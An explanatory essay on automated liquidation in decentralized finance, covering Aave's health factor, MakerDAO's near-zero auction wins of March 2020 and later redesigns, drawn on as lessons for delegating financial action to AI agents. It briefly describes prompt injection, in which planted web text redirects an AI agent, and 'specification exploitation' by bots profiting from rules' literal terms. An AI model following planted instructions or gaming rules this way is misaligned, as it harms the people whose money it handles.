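# What automated liquidation failures in decentralized finance teach about delegating action to autonomous agents

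## How automated liquidation works and what it delegates

Automated liquidation is how lending services on public blockchains recover a loan when its collateral has lost too much value. Anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more in return, without approval from a court or loan officer. These services are part of decentralized finance (DeFi), in which blockchain programs replace banks and brokers in lending, trading and derivatives. The largest DeFi lender, Aave, had $11.89 billion in active loans on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aave's Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL and $11.89 Billion*.

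Liquidation systems have failed several times since 2020. Blockchains keep a public record of every step, so these failures are unusually good evidence of what can happen when people let machines take financial actions for them. Software built on language models now holds and spends money too, so the same evidence can help people decide what to delegate to it.

### Transactions, contracts and loans

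A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. On Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts most of Aave's lending, a user changes the ledger by sending a transaction, an instruction signed with an account's private key. According to the ethereum.org guide *Transactions*, the transaction joins a pool of others and takes effect only when a validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, puts it into a block. The sender pays a fee equal to the amount of computation used times a price per unit, according to a companion guide, *Gas and fees*. In an example from *Transactions*, the fee for sending 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) is 0.0042 ETH, or $8.40 if ETH trades at $2,000. Because blocks have limited room, when many traders send transactions at once during a crash, they must offer higher fees or wait longer, as Qin, Zhou and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study of DeFi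 Liquidations* (2021).

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain, and a protocol is the set of smart contracts that makes up one DeFi service. A contract runs only when a transaction from outside calls it. It has no built-in access to market prices, so it depends on an oracle, the mechanism that supplies asset prices to a protocol. Aave uses prices from Chainlink, an outside data network. Other protocols read prices from exchanges on the same blockchain, where traders can manipulate them.

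Borrowers are anonymous, so lenders cannot sue them if they default. Protocols therefore require loans to be overcollateralized, meaning the borrower deposits assets worth more than the amount borrowed. Some borrowers want cash without selling their ETH, and others want to make a larger bet on their collateral. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff study of Aave's third version (V3), identified borrowers who use the loan to buy more collateral, deposit it and borrow again. They were only 2% of active borrowers, but the median borrower in this group borrowed larger sums and was liquidated twice, compared with once for the median borrower outside it.

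### The health factor

A single ratio determines when a loan is open to liquidation:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

The protocol sets the threshold for each asset as a percentage, which is lower for assets with volatile prices. Anyone may liquidate a position whose health factor is below 1.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH at $2,000 each, the threshold is 80%, and the debt is $14,000. The health factor is 20,000 × 0.8 ÷ 14,000, or 1.14. It reaches 1 when ETH falls to $1,750. At $1,700 the collateral is worth $17,000 and the health factor is 0.97. A liquidation bot is a privately run program that carries out liquidations for profit (the protocol MakerDAO calls such operators keepers). One of these bots now repays half the debt, $7,000, and receives $7,350 of ETH, which includes a 5% bonus. The borrower keeps $9,650 of ETH against a debt of $7,000, and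 the health factor rises to 1.10. The bot gains $350, less the transaction fee.

On Aave V3, a bot can usually repay at most half of a loan's debt when liquidating it. The bot may repay all of the debt once the health factor drops below 0.95, but bots seldom wait that long. LlamaRisk, a firm that analyses risk for Aave, reported in March 2026 that the median loan had a health factor of 0.9987 just before liquidation and 1.125 just after.

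### When liquidation makes a loan worse

Liquidation is meant to improve a loan's health factor, but it does so only if the collateral is worth more than the debt plus the bonus on it. Let C be the value of the collateral, D the debt, t the threshold, b the bonus and r the amount repaid. Liquidation changes the health factor from tC ÷ D to t(C − r(1 + b)) ÷ (D − r). The second expression is larger than the first only when C ÷ D > 1 + b. Multiplying both sides by t shows that the health factor must already exceed t × (1 + b) for liquidation to improve it. Qin and colleagues derive this in an appendix. For the loan above, the limit is 0.8 × 1.05, or 0.84, which corresponds to an ETH price of $1,470.

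| ETH price | Collateral value | Health factor | Health factor after a bot repays $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20,000 | 1.14 | no liquidation allowed |
| $1,700 | $17,000 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| $1,610 | $16,100 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| $1,470 | $14,700 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| $1,450 | $14,500 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

*Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees (2026)* applies a stricter test and counts a loan as healthy only if liquidation returns the health factor to at least 1. Repaying half the debt no longer meets that test below $1,610.

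In the last row, where the price is $1,450, the collateral is still worth $500 more than the debt. But liquidators who take all $14,500 of it at a 5% bonus repay only about $13,810, which leaves $190 of debt with no collateral even if the price falls no further. Debt is called bad debt when its collateral is gone or worth less than the loan.

This happened on Aave's second version on November 22, 2022. A single trader had borrowed about $38 million of CRV, the token of the exchange Curve, against a dollar-pegged token. CRV then rose by 75% in a day, and the value of the debt rose with it. *Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna, 2022) calculates that, with the 4.5% liquidation bonus, each liquidation would do harm once the debt passed 95.69% of the collateral. Liquidators continued past that point, and Aave ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt. The paper attributes the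 loss to the liquidation rule and not to the price swing. That seems too strong, since the price rise brought the debt to the threshold, but the calculation that liquidations did harm beyond it is hard to dispute.

To address this, Warmuz and colleagues propose a bonus that shrinks as the loan deteriorates and vanishes when debt equals collateral. They simulated 20,000 price paths for the CRV loan. Under the existing rule, about 85% of the paths ended in bad debt, which averaged $820,000 when it occurred. Under the paper's alternatives, about 19% did, but the average rose to $1.4 million. Two of the three authors worked at 0VIX, a competing lending protocol, and the paper used its simulator.

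Aave's fourth version (V4) instead raises the bonus as the health factor falls. It went live on March 30, 2026, according to The Block's *Aave V4 launches on Ethereum mainnet with 'hub-and-spoke' architecture* (2026). LlamaRisk proposed that the bonus in V4's main market rise to 1.25 times the V3 level by the time the health factor falls to 0.90. For the loan above, the bonus would be 6.25%, and the health factor below which liquidation does harm would move from 0.84 to 0.85. A higher bonus could attract bots to loans that would otherwise go unliquidated and get worse, but it also takes more of the collateral that is already running short. Bots already act promptly in ordinary markets, so the higher bonus would have to prove useful in a crash, when fees are high and selling collateral is risky.

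### How forced sales push prices down

A bot that receives $7,350 of ETH usually sells it, often within the same transaction, and a large enough sale lowers the market price. When the oracle sends the lower price to the protocol, the health factors of other loans fall, and some of those loans can then be liquidated and their collateral sold too. Because bots compete to be first, borrowers have less time to add collateral and buyers have less time to step in.

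McFarlane (2025), in *Toxicity Bounds for Dynamic Liquidation Incentives*, includes this effect in the worsening condition, multiplying the limit by a factor for the sale's price impact. In the example, a factor above about 1.19 would raise the limit above 1, so even the first liquidation, at a health factor just under 1, would leave the loan worse off.

Loans' liquidation prices tend to cluster, which makes a chain reaction easier to start. On December 5, 2026, EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* reported about $45 million of liquidations within two hours, with ETH at $1,417 after falling nearly 13% in a day. Three more positions, holding 209,651 ETH, would become open to liquidation at prices between $1,388 and $1,396, so a further fall of about 2% would have reached all three.

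It is difficult to measure how much liquidations themselves move prices. Chiu and Danisman examined Aave V3 on Ethereum from January 2023 to May 2025 and found that ten waves made up roughly 80% of all liquidated value. The largest, in August 2024, totaled $258 million. Small loans were liquidated first, and large ones followed in the two hours before the peak. The study compared the prices of liquidated tokens over the twenty days after each wave with those of Litecoin, which DeFi lenders do not take as collateral, and with a broad crypto index. It found no statistically significant lasting effect. This is decent evidence against lasting damage from waves of this size, but it provides little evidence about spirals, because daily prices would miss a plunge that reversed within hours. A derivatives market faced a harsher test on October 10, 2025, when a liquidation cascade led exchanges to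 close winning traders' positions to cover losses, a last resort known as auto-deleveraging.

### Fixed discounts and auctions

The bonus in the worked example is a fixed discount. The protocol announces it in advance, and the first bot to act takes it. Morpho, another lending protocol, describes its liquidations this way and stresses that they are not auctions. A protocol can instead hold an auction, in which bidders compete over how much collateral they get.

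Qin and colleagues compared the two methods when both were in wide use. Their study covers 28,138 liquidations on Aave, Compound, dYdX and MakerDAO between April 2019 and April 2021, in which liquidators bought $807 million of collateral and made $63.6 million. The first three protocols used fixed discounts. MakerDAO held auctions in two phases. Bidders first offered to repay a growing share of the debt in exchange for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the whole debt, they competed by accepting less and less collateral, and the borrower got the rest back.

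An auction can find the smallest discount that somebody will accept, but it takes time. MakerDAO's auctions lasted about two hours on average, and in 641 of them the winner lost money because the price moved in the meantime. They also drew only 1.99 bidders on average. A fixed-discount liquidation fits into a single transaction, so a bot needs almost no money of its own. It can pay with a flash loan, which it takes out and repays within that transaction. Bots competed fiercely for these liquidations, 74% of which paid an above-average transaction fee.

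Borrowers did better under auctions. On loans of one common type, liquidators' monthly profit relative to collateral was consistently lower on MakerDAO than on Compound, except in March 2020, when bidders won MakerDAO auctions with bids near zero. The size of the gap is uncertain because in some months a platform had only about a dozen of these liquidations. The exception matters more than the averages because liquidation systems exist to handle months like March 2020.

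Fixed discounts had their own defect, which Qin and colleagues call over-liquidation. In their worked example, repaying $2,500 would have brought the health factor back to 1, yet the rule let the bot repay $7,000. A bot could raise the total to about $8,250 by first repaying slightly under $2,500, which left the loan barely unhealthy, and then repaying half of what remained. This was possible because the cap applied to each liquidation separately and nothing prevented a second one. The strategy is a small example of specification exploitation, which means profiting from the literal terms of a rule in a way its designers did not intend. Qin and colleagues had not seen anyone use it, but their replay of one real liquidation showed that it would have added $53,960 to the profit.

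Aave V4 replaces the fixed share with a limit based on the loan's health factor. In *Overview of Aave V4's Liquidation Engine*, Aave Labs explains that a bot may normally repay only enough to bring the loan to a target health factor, and compares the rising bonus to a Dutch auction, in which the terms improve until somebody accepts. The amount a bot can repay therefore depends on the target. At the target of 1.24 that LlamaRisk proposed for the main market, with the bonus held at 5%, a bot could repay about $9,400 of the example loan, which is more than V3 would have allowed.

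### Three delegations

People hand over decisions at three separate points in such a system, and each can fail on its own.

One handover in automated liquidation is of decisions from people to a fixed rule. When a borrower gets into trouble, bank staff can choose to call the borrower, wait or restructure the loan, whereas a smart contract just applies a set threshold. Chiu and Danisman credit this with benefits. Aave V3 reported no bad debt on Ethereum in 2024 and ran on a far thinner interest margin than five large US banks, where 0.59% of loans were non-performing. But borrowers lost 5 to 10% of the liquidated value in fees, and 10 to 30% in total if one counts the price recovery they missed, measured at its highest point.

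The rule depends on outside bots. A contract cannot start itself, so the protocol can only offer a reward for liquidating a loan, and no one is obliged to do it. Qin and colleagues counted 350 loans on Compound that were open to liquidation but would have lost a liquidator money at a transaction cost of $100. Those were small loans in a calm month, but large loans can also become unprofitable to liquidate when fees soar or nobody wants to hold the collateral.

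The third handover is the choice of a protocol's settings, which include thresholds, bonuses and caps. Governance, which consists of token-holder votes and delegated officers, changes these settings. Software was first used to recommend changes, which token holders then decided on. Aave DAO's *Chaos Labs Risk Parameter Updates* (2023), for example, put 14 changes across six assets to a vote, based on hundreds of thousands of simulations by the risk firm Chaos Labs. In March 2026 an automated risk agent made its first update to Aave's settings. A wrong setting can do more damage than a faulty bot, because it affects every bot, including those that work correctly.

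### Rule-driven bots and AI agents

Nearly all liquidation bots to date have followed rules their operators wrote in advance. Such a bot reads health factors, calculates whether the bonus exceeds its costs, and sends a transaction if it does. Even a fast, sophisticated bot of this kind does nothing outside its code. An AI agent is a system built on a language model or other learned policy that chooses its own steps towards a goal and can act, for example by signing payments. Its operator might ask it to earn a return on some ETH and let it decide whether to lend, trade or liquidate other people's loans.

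*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, identifies the connection between agents and blockchains as the main difficulty. A language model's output can vary between runs on identical input, while a blockchain executes whatever it receives exactly and irreversibly. The survey's categories range from agents that only read the ledger, through agents that draft transactions for approval, to agents that sign transactions on their own. Signing matters most because whoever can use an account's private key controls its assets.

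An AI agent also reads text, so it may follow instructions that someone has planted on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. A false price can mislead a rule-driven bot, but text on a web page cannot give it new instructions. However, an AI agent might notice that a price is absurd and hold back, where a bot without a check for that case would go ahead. Both kinds of program use the same protocols and get the same rewards for acting first.

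## MakerDAO, March 2020: auctions won with bids near zero

On March 12 and 13, 2020, the price of ETH collapsed, and the collateral of about 1,200 MakerDAO loans went to auction. Bidders got more than a third of the lots for almost nothing. The contracts ran as written and accepted any bid, however low. The design relied on competing bots to raise the price, but for several hours most of them could not bid.

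MakerDAO lends DAI, a token it aims to keep at $1. A borrower locks collateral in an account called a vault and receives newly created DAI. In 2020 an ETH vault had to hold collateral worth at least 150% of its debt, which corresponds to a liquidation threshold of two thirds in the health factor. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on the protocol's settings and bear its losses. If auctions raise too little DAI, the protocol creates and sells new MKR, which shrinks existing holders' shares.

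### A two-phase auction with a ten-minute window

MakerDAO's two-phase auctions were English auctions, in which bids start low and rise. Suppose a vault holds 50 ETH against a debt of 5,000 DAI and ETH trades at $140. The collateral is worth $7,000, or 140% of the debt, so any keeper may start an auction. A 13% penalty raises the target to 5,650 DAI. Once a bid for all 50 ETH reaches that target, the second phase begins, and keepers compete by offering to accept less ETH for the same 5,650 DAI. If bidding stops at 97% of the market price, the winner takes 41.6 ETH and the borrower gets 8.4 ETH back.

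A bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. During a governance call on March 12 (MakerDAO, *Episode 77*, 2020), one participant asked whether $0 was a valid bid, and another confirmed that it was. The lowest possible bid was actually one wei of DAI (10⁻¹⁸ DAI). A keeper that won the example auction with one wei would take all 50 ETH. The borrower would get nothing back, and MakerDAO would have 5,000 DAI of bad debt.

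Bidding also tied up money. A keeper had to hand over its DAI with the bid and got it back only if someone outbid it. If it won, it held ETH, which it had to sell for DAI before it could bid again.

In calm markets this hardly mattered. In *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System*, a TU Wien thesis covering November 2019 to November 2020, Kjäer (2021) found that the median ETH auction outside the two crash days brought in 97.4% of the market price. That was good for borrowers but left keepers thin profits, which Kjäer suspects kept new bidders away. Qin and colleagues counted about two bidders per auction over a longer period, which also suggests there was little spare capacity.

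### From the price fall to the first free ETH

ETH fell 43% on March 12, from $194 to $111, its largest one-day loss up to then, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. Traders rushed to move and sell their coins, and their transactions exceeded Ethereum's capacity. The average price of computation rose more than sixfold, to almost 80 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH). Hourly averages reached about 200 gwei that day and passed 400 the next.

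The congestion interfered with MakerDAO's prices first. The protocol's oracle deliberately delayed price updates. One contract took the median of prices from approved sources, and another held it for an hour before releasing it to the rest of the protocol. If someone corrupted the price sources, people had an hour to respond. In an ordinary price fall, borrowers could see a lower price coming and add collateral or repay debt before the protocol used it.

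Many did so on March 12. Kjäer calculated that over the two days borrowers saved vaults with 21.5 million DAI of debt from liquidation, while vaults with 18.1 million DAI of debt were liquidated.

But the delay also let the contracts' price fall behind the market. High fees held back the transactions that carried new prices, so the old price lasted even longer than the design intended. At one point MakerDAO's contracts were using $166 when ETH traded near $130. When the update arrived, the contracts' price dropped by more than 20% in a single step, and a great many vaults became open to liquidation at once. Services such as DeFi Saver, which manage vaults automatically, could not rescue many of their users because, as Glassnode explains, the drop took vaults from above the level that triggers a rescue straight to below the 150% limit.

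Keepers started the auctions promptly. The median time from a vault falling below the limit to its liquidation was 2.6 minutes, compared with 0.2 minutes on other days. So seizing the collateral worked fairly well even in the worst hours, and the problems began when it had to be sold.

Bids had to be in DAI, which was scarce because borrowers were buying it to repay debts and keepers were buying it to bid. Its price on Coinbase reached $1.126. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) describes centralized exchanges as the only real source of DAI by then, and congestion slowed transfers to and from them. Keepers also faced the risk that ETH would keep falling while they waited. Anthony Xie, the founder of a crypto trading tool, wrote in a CoinDesk opinion piece that some keepers bought ETH for 170 DAI and sold it two hours later at 130.

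Prices at the auctions then collapsed. Almost 800 ETH auctions ended between 3 and 4 p.m. on March 12, and in Kjäer's data at least three quarters of them closed near zero. Bidding recovered between 5 and 11 p.m., and most lots sold at far more reasonable prices, but between 1 and 2 a.m. on March 13 at least half again closed near zero. The rules did not change during this time, so the evening recovery is good evidence that the presence or absence of rival bids determined the price.

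Even a keeper that had DAI and was willing to pay high fees could fail to get a bid through. Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* reconstructs auction 1866 from the firm's archive of pending transactions. A bot sent a zero bid at 15:59:50 UTC with a fee rate of 200 gwei, and the bid entered a block 26 seconds later. At 16:08:01, about two minutes before the window closed, another keeper sent a much higher bid with a fee rate of 450 gwei. That bid never took effect. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and processes them in order, and an earlier transaction from this keeper, with a lower fee, had dropped out of the waiting pool. Until the keeper replaced it, none of its later transactions could be processed, whatever fee they offered. The keeper tried again at 16:15:31 with 4,500 gwei, but the auction was over.

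The bot spotted a bargain, bid on it and raised the fee when the bid did not go through, and its operator presumably wanted each of those steps. Its code apparently did not check why the bid had not gone through. Blocknative says many automated trading systems handle such gaps badly or not at all.

### The four keepers

Roughly four operators ran keepers during the crash, according to MakerDAO. One was the Maker Foundation, which was then building up the project. Its bot had technical problems, made worse by the congestion, and could not place bids for several hours. Kjäer adds that the bot had no proper strategy for setting fees; developers merged an improvement on March 13.

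Another operator kept bidding until it ran out of DAI, then could not bid for several hours until it found more. The other two submitted zero bids.

Early accounts disagree on how many bidders offered close to nothing. Participants on the governance call knew of only one such keeper, which was paying 300 gwei to get its bids through. Glassnode describes one bot that found the opportunity and several copycats that joined in after noticing the strange results. Every bid on Ethereum is public, so other operators can see a profitable gap in the rules as soon as someone uses it.

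### Counting auctions and losses

Published totals differ mainly because the sources count different things. MakerDAO gives about 1,200 vaults and 4,447 auctions. The contracts sold collateral in lots of up to 50 ETH, so one vault could require many auctions. The largest vault lost about 35,000 ETH, enough to fill 700 lots. Kjäer counts 4,094 auctions over the two days, but includes only auctions of ETH. The most quoted figures come from a research team called Whiterabbit, as reported by Xie: 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations (36.6%) sold the collateral for nothing, with a loss of $8.325 million.

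That $8.3 million is the value of the ETH won with zero bids. MakerDAO's own figure of about 5.4 million DAI is the debt that the auctions failed to recover. Vaults hold more collateral than debt, so the ETH figure should be larger, and most of the excess would have belonged to the borrowers. A community member quoted in The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) estimated that borrowers got back up to $2.5 million less collateral than they would have if the auctions had worked perfectly. The three figures are roughly consistent. Glassnode's lower figure of $4.5 million in unbacked DAI dates from before MakerDAO began selling MKR to cover the shortfall.

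The failure went beyond zero bids. Kjäer counted how many ETH auctions reached the second phase, which requires a bid that covers the debt and the 13% penalty.

| Period | ETH auctions | Covered debt and penalty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2019 to March 11, 2020 | 626 | 606 | 96.8% |
| March 12–13 | 4,094 | 1,210 | 29.6% |
| March 14–16 | 102 | 63 | 61.8% |
| March 17 to November 17, 2020 | 356 | 356 | 100% |

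On the two crash days 2,884 auctions fell short, about twice the number that Whiterabbit lists as free, so many lots sold for something but too little. Some of these sales may have repaid the loan and missed only part of the penalty, so the 29.6% success rate may make the protocol's performance look slightly worse than it was. The perfect record from March 17 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Although the price of ETH fell more than 30% in early September, 356 auctions over eight months strained the keepers far less than 4,094 in two days.

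### Whether someone jammed the network on purpose

Blocknative concluded from its archive that the liquidations were engineered. At exactly 09:00 UTC on March 12, it recorded a rapid rise in transactions that would never enter a block. The rate of these transactions doubled about 35 minutes later. Many came from bots that repeatedly sent the same transaction with slight changes. One bot sent 418 versions in under an hour, most with the same fee. Such bots typically offered 5 gwei when a transaction needed about 30 gwei to get through. More than 20 addresses showed this pattern within one minute.

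Ethereum's software normally blocks this kind of flooding by requiring a replacement transaction to offer a fee at least 10% higher than the original. But overloaded computers were dropping low-fee transactions from their waiting pools without keeping a record of them, so they accepted the next version as new. According to Blocknative, the flood crowded out other people's transactions and distorted fee estimates based on the pool's contents. Both effects would have hurt honest keepers.

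On April 1, MakerDAO said there was not enough evidence to support or dismiss the theory of a coordinated attack. Blocknative published later, so MakerDAO's statement does not assess Blocknative's data. Kjäer summarizes the theory without testing it.

The data are decent evidence that bots made the congestion worse, but much weaker evidence that anyone did this to win auctions. Blocknative places much of the flooding in the morning, hours before the worst run of zero bids, and does not connect any flooding address to a zero bidder. It also concedes that the pattern may have come from backrunning, in which a bot tries to get its transaction placed directly behind someone else's. The firm describes its findings as still in progress, and it sells tools for monitoring this problem. Panic selling would have clogged the network anyway, so a keeper could have won with a zero bid without causing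 any of the congestion, even if an attacker added to it.

### One active bidder is enough

The model in *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (Darlin, Papadis and Tassiulas, 2020) shows how an auction can end at a near-zero price without a bidding ring. All keepers know the market price of ETH, but their costs of taking part differ: transaction fees, the loss on converting ETH back to DAI, and the return they give up by keeping DAI ready. A keeper will bid up to the market price minus its own costs.

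Suppose one keeper has costs of 2% and a second has costs of 3.5%. The second drops out when the price reaches 96.5% of market value. The first could afford to pay 98%, but it wins at about 96.5%, because nobody is left to push it further. The runner-up's limit sets the price:

winning price ≈ market price × (1 − runner-up's costs)

If the second keeper disappears, the formula no longer includes a runner-up. The first keeper values the ETH as before, but it only has to bid the minimum the contract accepts, which was one wei.

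The rivals dropped out on March 12 because the Foundation's bot had broken down and another keeper had run out of DAI, not because they had agreed to step aside. The two operators making zero bids could also avoid competing with each other without an agreement, because hundreds of lots were open at once. A keeper that found a zero bid on one lot could do better by moving to a lot with no bid than by starting a contest over the first.

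The two may still have colluded, but the low prices are not evidence of it, and anyone who tried to detect collusion between trading bots from prices alone would have been misled. The zero bids are better described as specification exploitation. MakerDAO meant the auctions to find a market price, but the rules only required that a winning bid be the highest after ten minutes.

Participants on the governance call also worried that free ETH would help the winning bidder keep winning. With so much to spend, it could outbid anyone who returned, so others had little reason to pay high fees to compete. The evening's recovery suggests that this fear was exaggerated, although the zero bids came back during the night.

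### A known fault that nobody could fix for a day

MakerDAO's developers and token holders discussed the zero bids while the auctions were still running. One participant suggested a minimum bid, perhaps 50% of the market price, and another thought developers could write such a change fairly quickly. But MakerDAO had a timelock, which made every approved change wait 24 hours before taking effect. The timelock was there to prevent anyone from seizing control of governance and rewriting the contracts before others noticed. During the crash, it also kept the faulty auction rule in force after participants had identified the problem.

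The community rejected the one drastic alternative, an emergency shutdown of the whole protocol. That left recruiting more keepers, but preparation was lacking there too. A trader on the call said their firm did not run a keeper because the instructions were not much help. In principle anyone could bid, but a newcomer could not realistically set up a bot in the middle of the crash.

On March 13, MKR holders voted to lengthen the bid window from ten minutes to six hours. Two days later, another vote shortened the timelock from 24 hours to four, which made repairs faster but left less time to catch a malicious change.

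### Who paid

MKR holders paid for the missing DAI. By March 29 the protocol had sold 20,980 new MKR for 5.3 million DAI, or about 253 DAI each. That was above the opening price of 200 DAI per MKR implied by the terms the risk team described on March 12, which suggests that buyers did compete in these auctions. MakerDAO had delayed the auctions for several days, so bidders had time to prepare.

Borrowers paid the rest. According to Xie, those who wanted compensation pointed out that MakerDAO's own application had told users to expect a 13% penalty. The contract did add a 13% fee to the debt, but no rule limited a borrower's total loss to 13%. A borrower could discover this only by working out how an auction ends when nobody competes. Opponents replied that the code was public, that borrowers could have run keepers to bid on their own collateral, and that compensation would set a bad precedent.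 The first two points are true, but reading the code or running a keeper is a lot to expect of an ordinary borrower.

MKR holders rejected any compensation for borrowers in a vote that ended on September 22, 2020. According to The Block, 38 holders with about 88,000 MKR took part, and 65% of the votes were against compensation. The Defiant's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims* explains that the proposed payments would have come from newly created MKR, which would have further diluted the voters' own holdings. Borrowers who held no MKR had no vote. In April a lawsuit had accused the Maker Foundation of misrepresenting the risks and sought more than $28 million from it and several affiliates.

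### Longer auctions and a cap

The six-hour window gave delayed bids time to arrive, but it worsened the DAI shortage. A bid could now tie up a keeper's money for six hours instead of ten minutes, so the same few keepers could cover fewer auctions.

Version 1.2 of the liquidation system, in force from August 31, 2020, dealt with this by limiting how much collateral could be at auction at any time. MakerDAO's *The Maker Protocol’s Liquidations System Upgrade 1.2 Is Live* (2020) explains that keepers were few and had limited funds, so they needed time to sell what they had won before bidding again. In a brief crash, the cap would also keep borrowers from losing all their collateral before the price recovered.

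The contract set the cap at 20 million DAI of debt and penalties across all running auctions. Kjäer found that the total never exceeded 391,928 DAI between the launch and mid-November 2020, so the cap had no effect. It might not have had much effect in March either, because Kjäer's figures put the debt liquidated over both crash days at 18.1 million DAI, or about 20.5 million with penalties, and these auctions did not all run at the same time. A tighter cap would have protected the keepers' funds better, but more unsafe vaults would have had to wait to be liquidated while the price of ETH fell.

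### Version 2.0: a price that falls

Version 2.0, which MKR holders approved in March 2021, replaced the English auction with a Dutch one, in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. The specification, MakerDAO's *MIP45* (2021), sets the starting price at the delayed oracle price plus a margin. A keeper that accepts the current price gets the collateral immediately and doesn't have to buy the whole lot.

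With immediate settlement, bids are no longer locked, and a keeper can take the collateral, sell it for DAI and pay within one transaction. As in fixed-discount liquidations, a bot then needs almost no money of its own, as long as DAI is for sale somewhere on the blockchain. Under the previous version, a bidder needed 50,000 DAI to take part. If auctions had settled immediately in March 2020, the keeper that ran out of DAI might have carried on, and others could have joined with little money. Bots would still have needed to get their transactions through, so the change addresses the shortage of money more directly than the congestion.

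In the specification's example, the delayed oracle price of ETH is 200 DAI and the margin is 20%, so the auction starts at 240 DAI per ETH. The auction has to raise 60,000 DAI from 347.32 ETH, and the price falls in a straight line towards zero over six hours.

| Time since start | Price per ETH | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 DAI | The auction opens |
| 1 h 7 min | 195 DAI | Alice buys 256.41 ETH for 50,000 DAI |
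| 2 h 24 min | 144 DAI | The price reaches 60% of its starting level |
| 3 h 15 min | 110 DAI | Bob buys the remaining 90.91 ETH for 10,000 DAI |

The protocol recovers its 60,000 DAI, but the borrower gets nothing back, because Bob pays so little per ETH that covering the last 10,000 DAI takes all the remaining collateral. If Alice had covered the whole sum at 195, the borrower would have kept about 39.6 ETH.

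Version 2.0 guards against such late, cheap sales. Once the price falls below a set fraction of the starting price, the contract accepts no more purchases until someone resets the auction, which then restarts from the latest oracle price plus the margin. MakerDAO uses 60% as an illustrative setting elsewhere in the document. With that setting, the limit in this example would be 144 DAI (60% of 240), and the contract would reject Bob's purchase at 110. At 144, the lowest price allowed, 69.4 ETH would have covered the last 10,000 DAI, and the borrower would have got 21.5 ETH back.

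This limit does more to prevent a repeat of March 2020 than the change from rising to falling prices. A lone keeper in a Dutch auction can wait for the price to fall, just as a lone keeper in the English auction could open with a bid of one wei. Waiting is risky only if someone else might buy first. If there is no rival, the reset limit stops the price from falling to zero.

### What the price delay does to a Dutch auction

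The one-hour delay remained in version 2.0, and it now affects the starting price as well as the moment of liquidation. MakerDAO notes that the price it uses is between one and two hours old. With a 20% margin and a limit of 60% of the starting price, collateral can sell only for between 72% and 120% of that old price. If the market has fallen by more than 28% since then, every price on offer is too high, and nobody will buy until a reset brings in a newer price.

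The numbers from March 12 come close to this. With an oracle price of $166, an auction on the example's settings would have opened at $199 and stopped accepting purchases below $120. The market price of about $130 was inside that range, but the auction would have taken more than two hours to reach it, while ETH was still moving. A steeper curve would get there sooner, but the specification lists dangers for curves that are too steep as well as too shallow. If the curve is too steep, a congested network may not process a keeper's purchase before the price has fallen well below what the keeper would have paid.

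The reset rule ties the sale to the oracle price, which can be far from the market price in a crash. *StableSims* (Kirillov and Chung, 2022), a simulation study of version 2.0, therefore overstates the rule's effect when it says the rule makes it impossible for an auction to settle too far from the market price.

### Caps per asset and a switch with four settings

Version 2.0 also gave each type of collateral its own cap in addition to the overall one, so that MakerDAO could match the amount on sale to what the market for that asset could absorb. A high cap allows forced sales to push the asset's price down further and increases the possible loss if someone corrupts the oracle, while a low cap lets unsafe vaults pile up and may leave bad debt.

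The new contracts came with a circuit breaker, a switch that halts some or all automated actions. It has four settings:

- 0: everything runs normally.
- 1: no new auctions can start.
- 2: no new auctions can start, and nobody can reset an expired one.
- 3: purchases stop too.

The intermediate settings are useful because halting everything also stops the sales that bring in DAI. At setting 1, MakerDAO could stop additional vaults from going to auction while keepers worked through the lots already on sale. As in version 1.2, governance can use the breaker without waiting for the timelock. The breaker can stop auctions but cannot rewrite their rules, so it is a narrower power than the one people wanted on March 12, 2020, and safer to exempt from the wait.

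In an English auction, the keeper that started the auction also got to make the first bid. Version 2.0 removed that advantage, so MakerDAO added a reward for starting or resetting an auction, made up of a flat fee and a percentage of the debt. This reward can be exploited if it exceeds the liquidation penalty and the transaction fees, because someone could open many small vaults, let them become unsafe and collect the reward for liquidating them. The specification therefore warns governance to keep rewards below the penalty.

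If the reward is too small, however, keepers wait. Kirillov and Chung replayed the prices and fees from the crash of May 19, 2021, with simulated keepers that acted only when it was profitable. With a flat fee of 100 DAI and 0.1% of the debt, an unsafe vault waited about 71 minutes on average for liquidation. Raising the flat fee to 500 DAI cut the wait to about 11 minutes, close to the simulation's minimum of ten, but increased total rewards from about 4,700 to 18,400 DAI. Raising the percentage to 1% instead was equally fast but cost about 25,200 DAI. The simulation leaves out network congestion and the oracle delay, so it is weak evidence of how version 2.0 would perform on a day like March 12.

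### The record of version 2.0

MakerDAO moved its main collateral to the new system shortly before that crash. The vote on ETH and WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin, opened on April 30, 2021. MakerDAO expected the change to put roughly 70% of all DAI under the new system (*Maker Governance Votes on ETH and WBTC Collateral Integration with Liquidations 2.0*, 2021).

Kjäer reported in August 2021 that almost all auctions had covered their debt since the changeover began. That period includes May 19, but Kjäer gives no separate figures for that day and calls for a proper evaluation of the system under stress. The result is encouraging but limited, because an average over several months can hide a few very bad hours. The old system had covered the debt in 96.8% of its auctions before March 12, 2020.

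## Mango Markets, Hyperliquid and Ethereum trading bots: profit from rules as written

The keepers that bid zero in March 2020 exploited a crash they had not caused, but in three later cases traders created the conditions themselves. Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token and borrowed about $110 million from the protocol Mango Markets against the gain. An unidentified trader left the exchange Hyperliquid with a losing bet on the token JELLY. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, lured Ethereum trading bots into trades that cost the bots' owners about $25 million.

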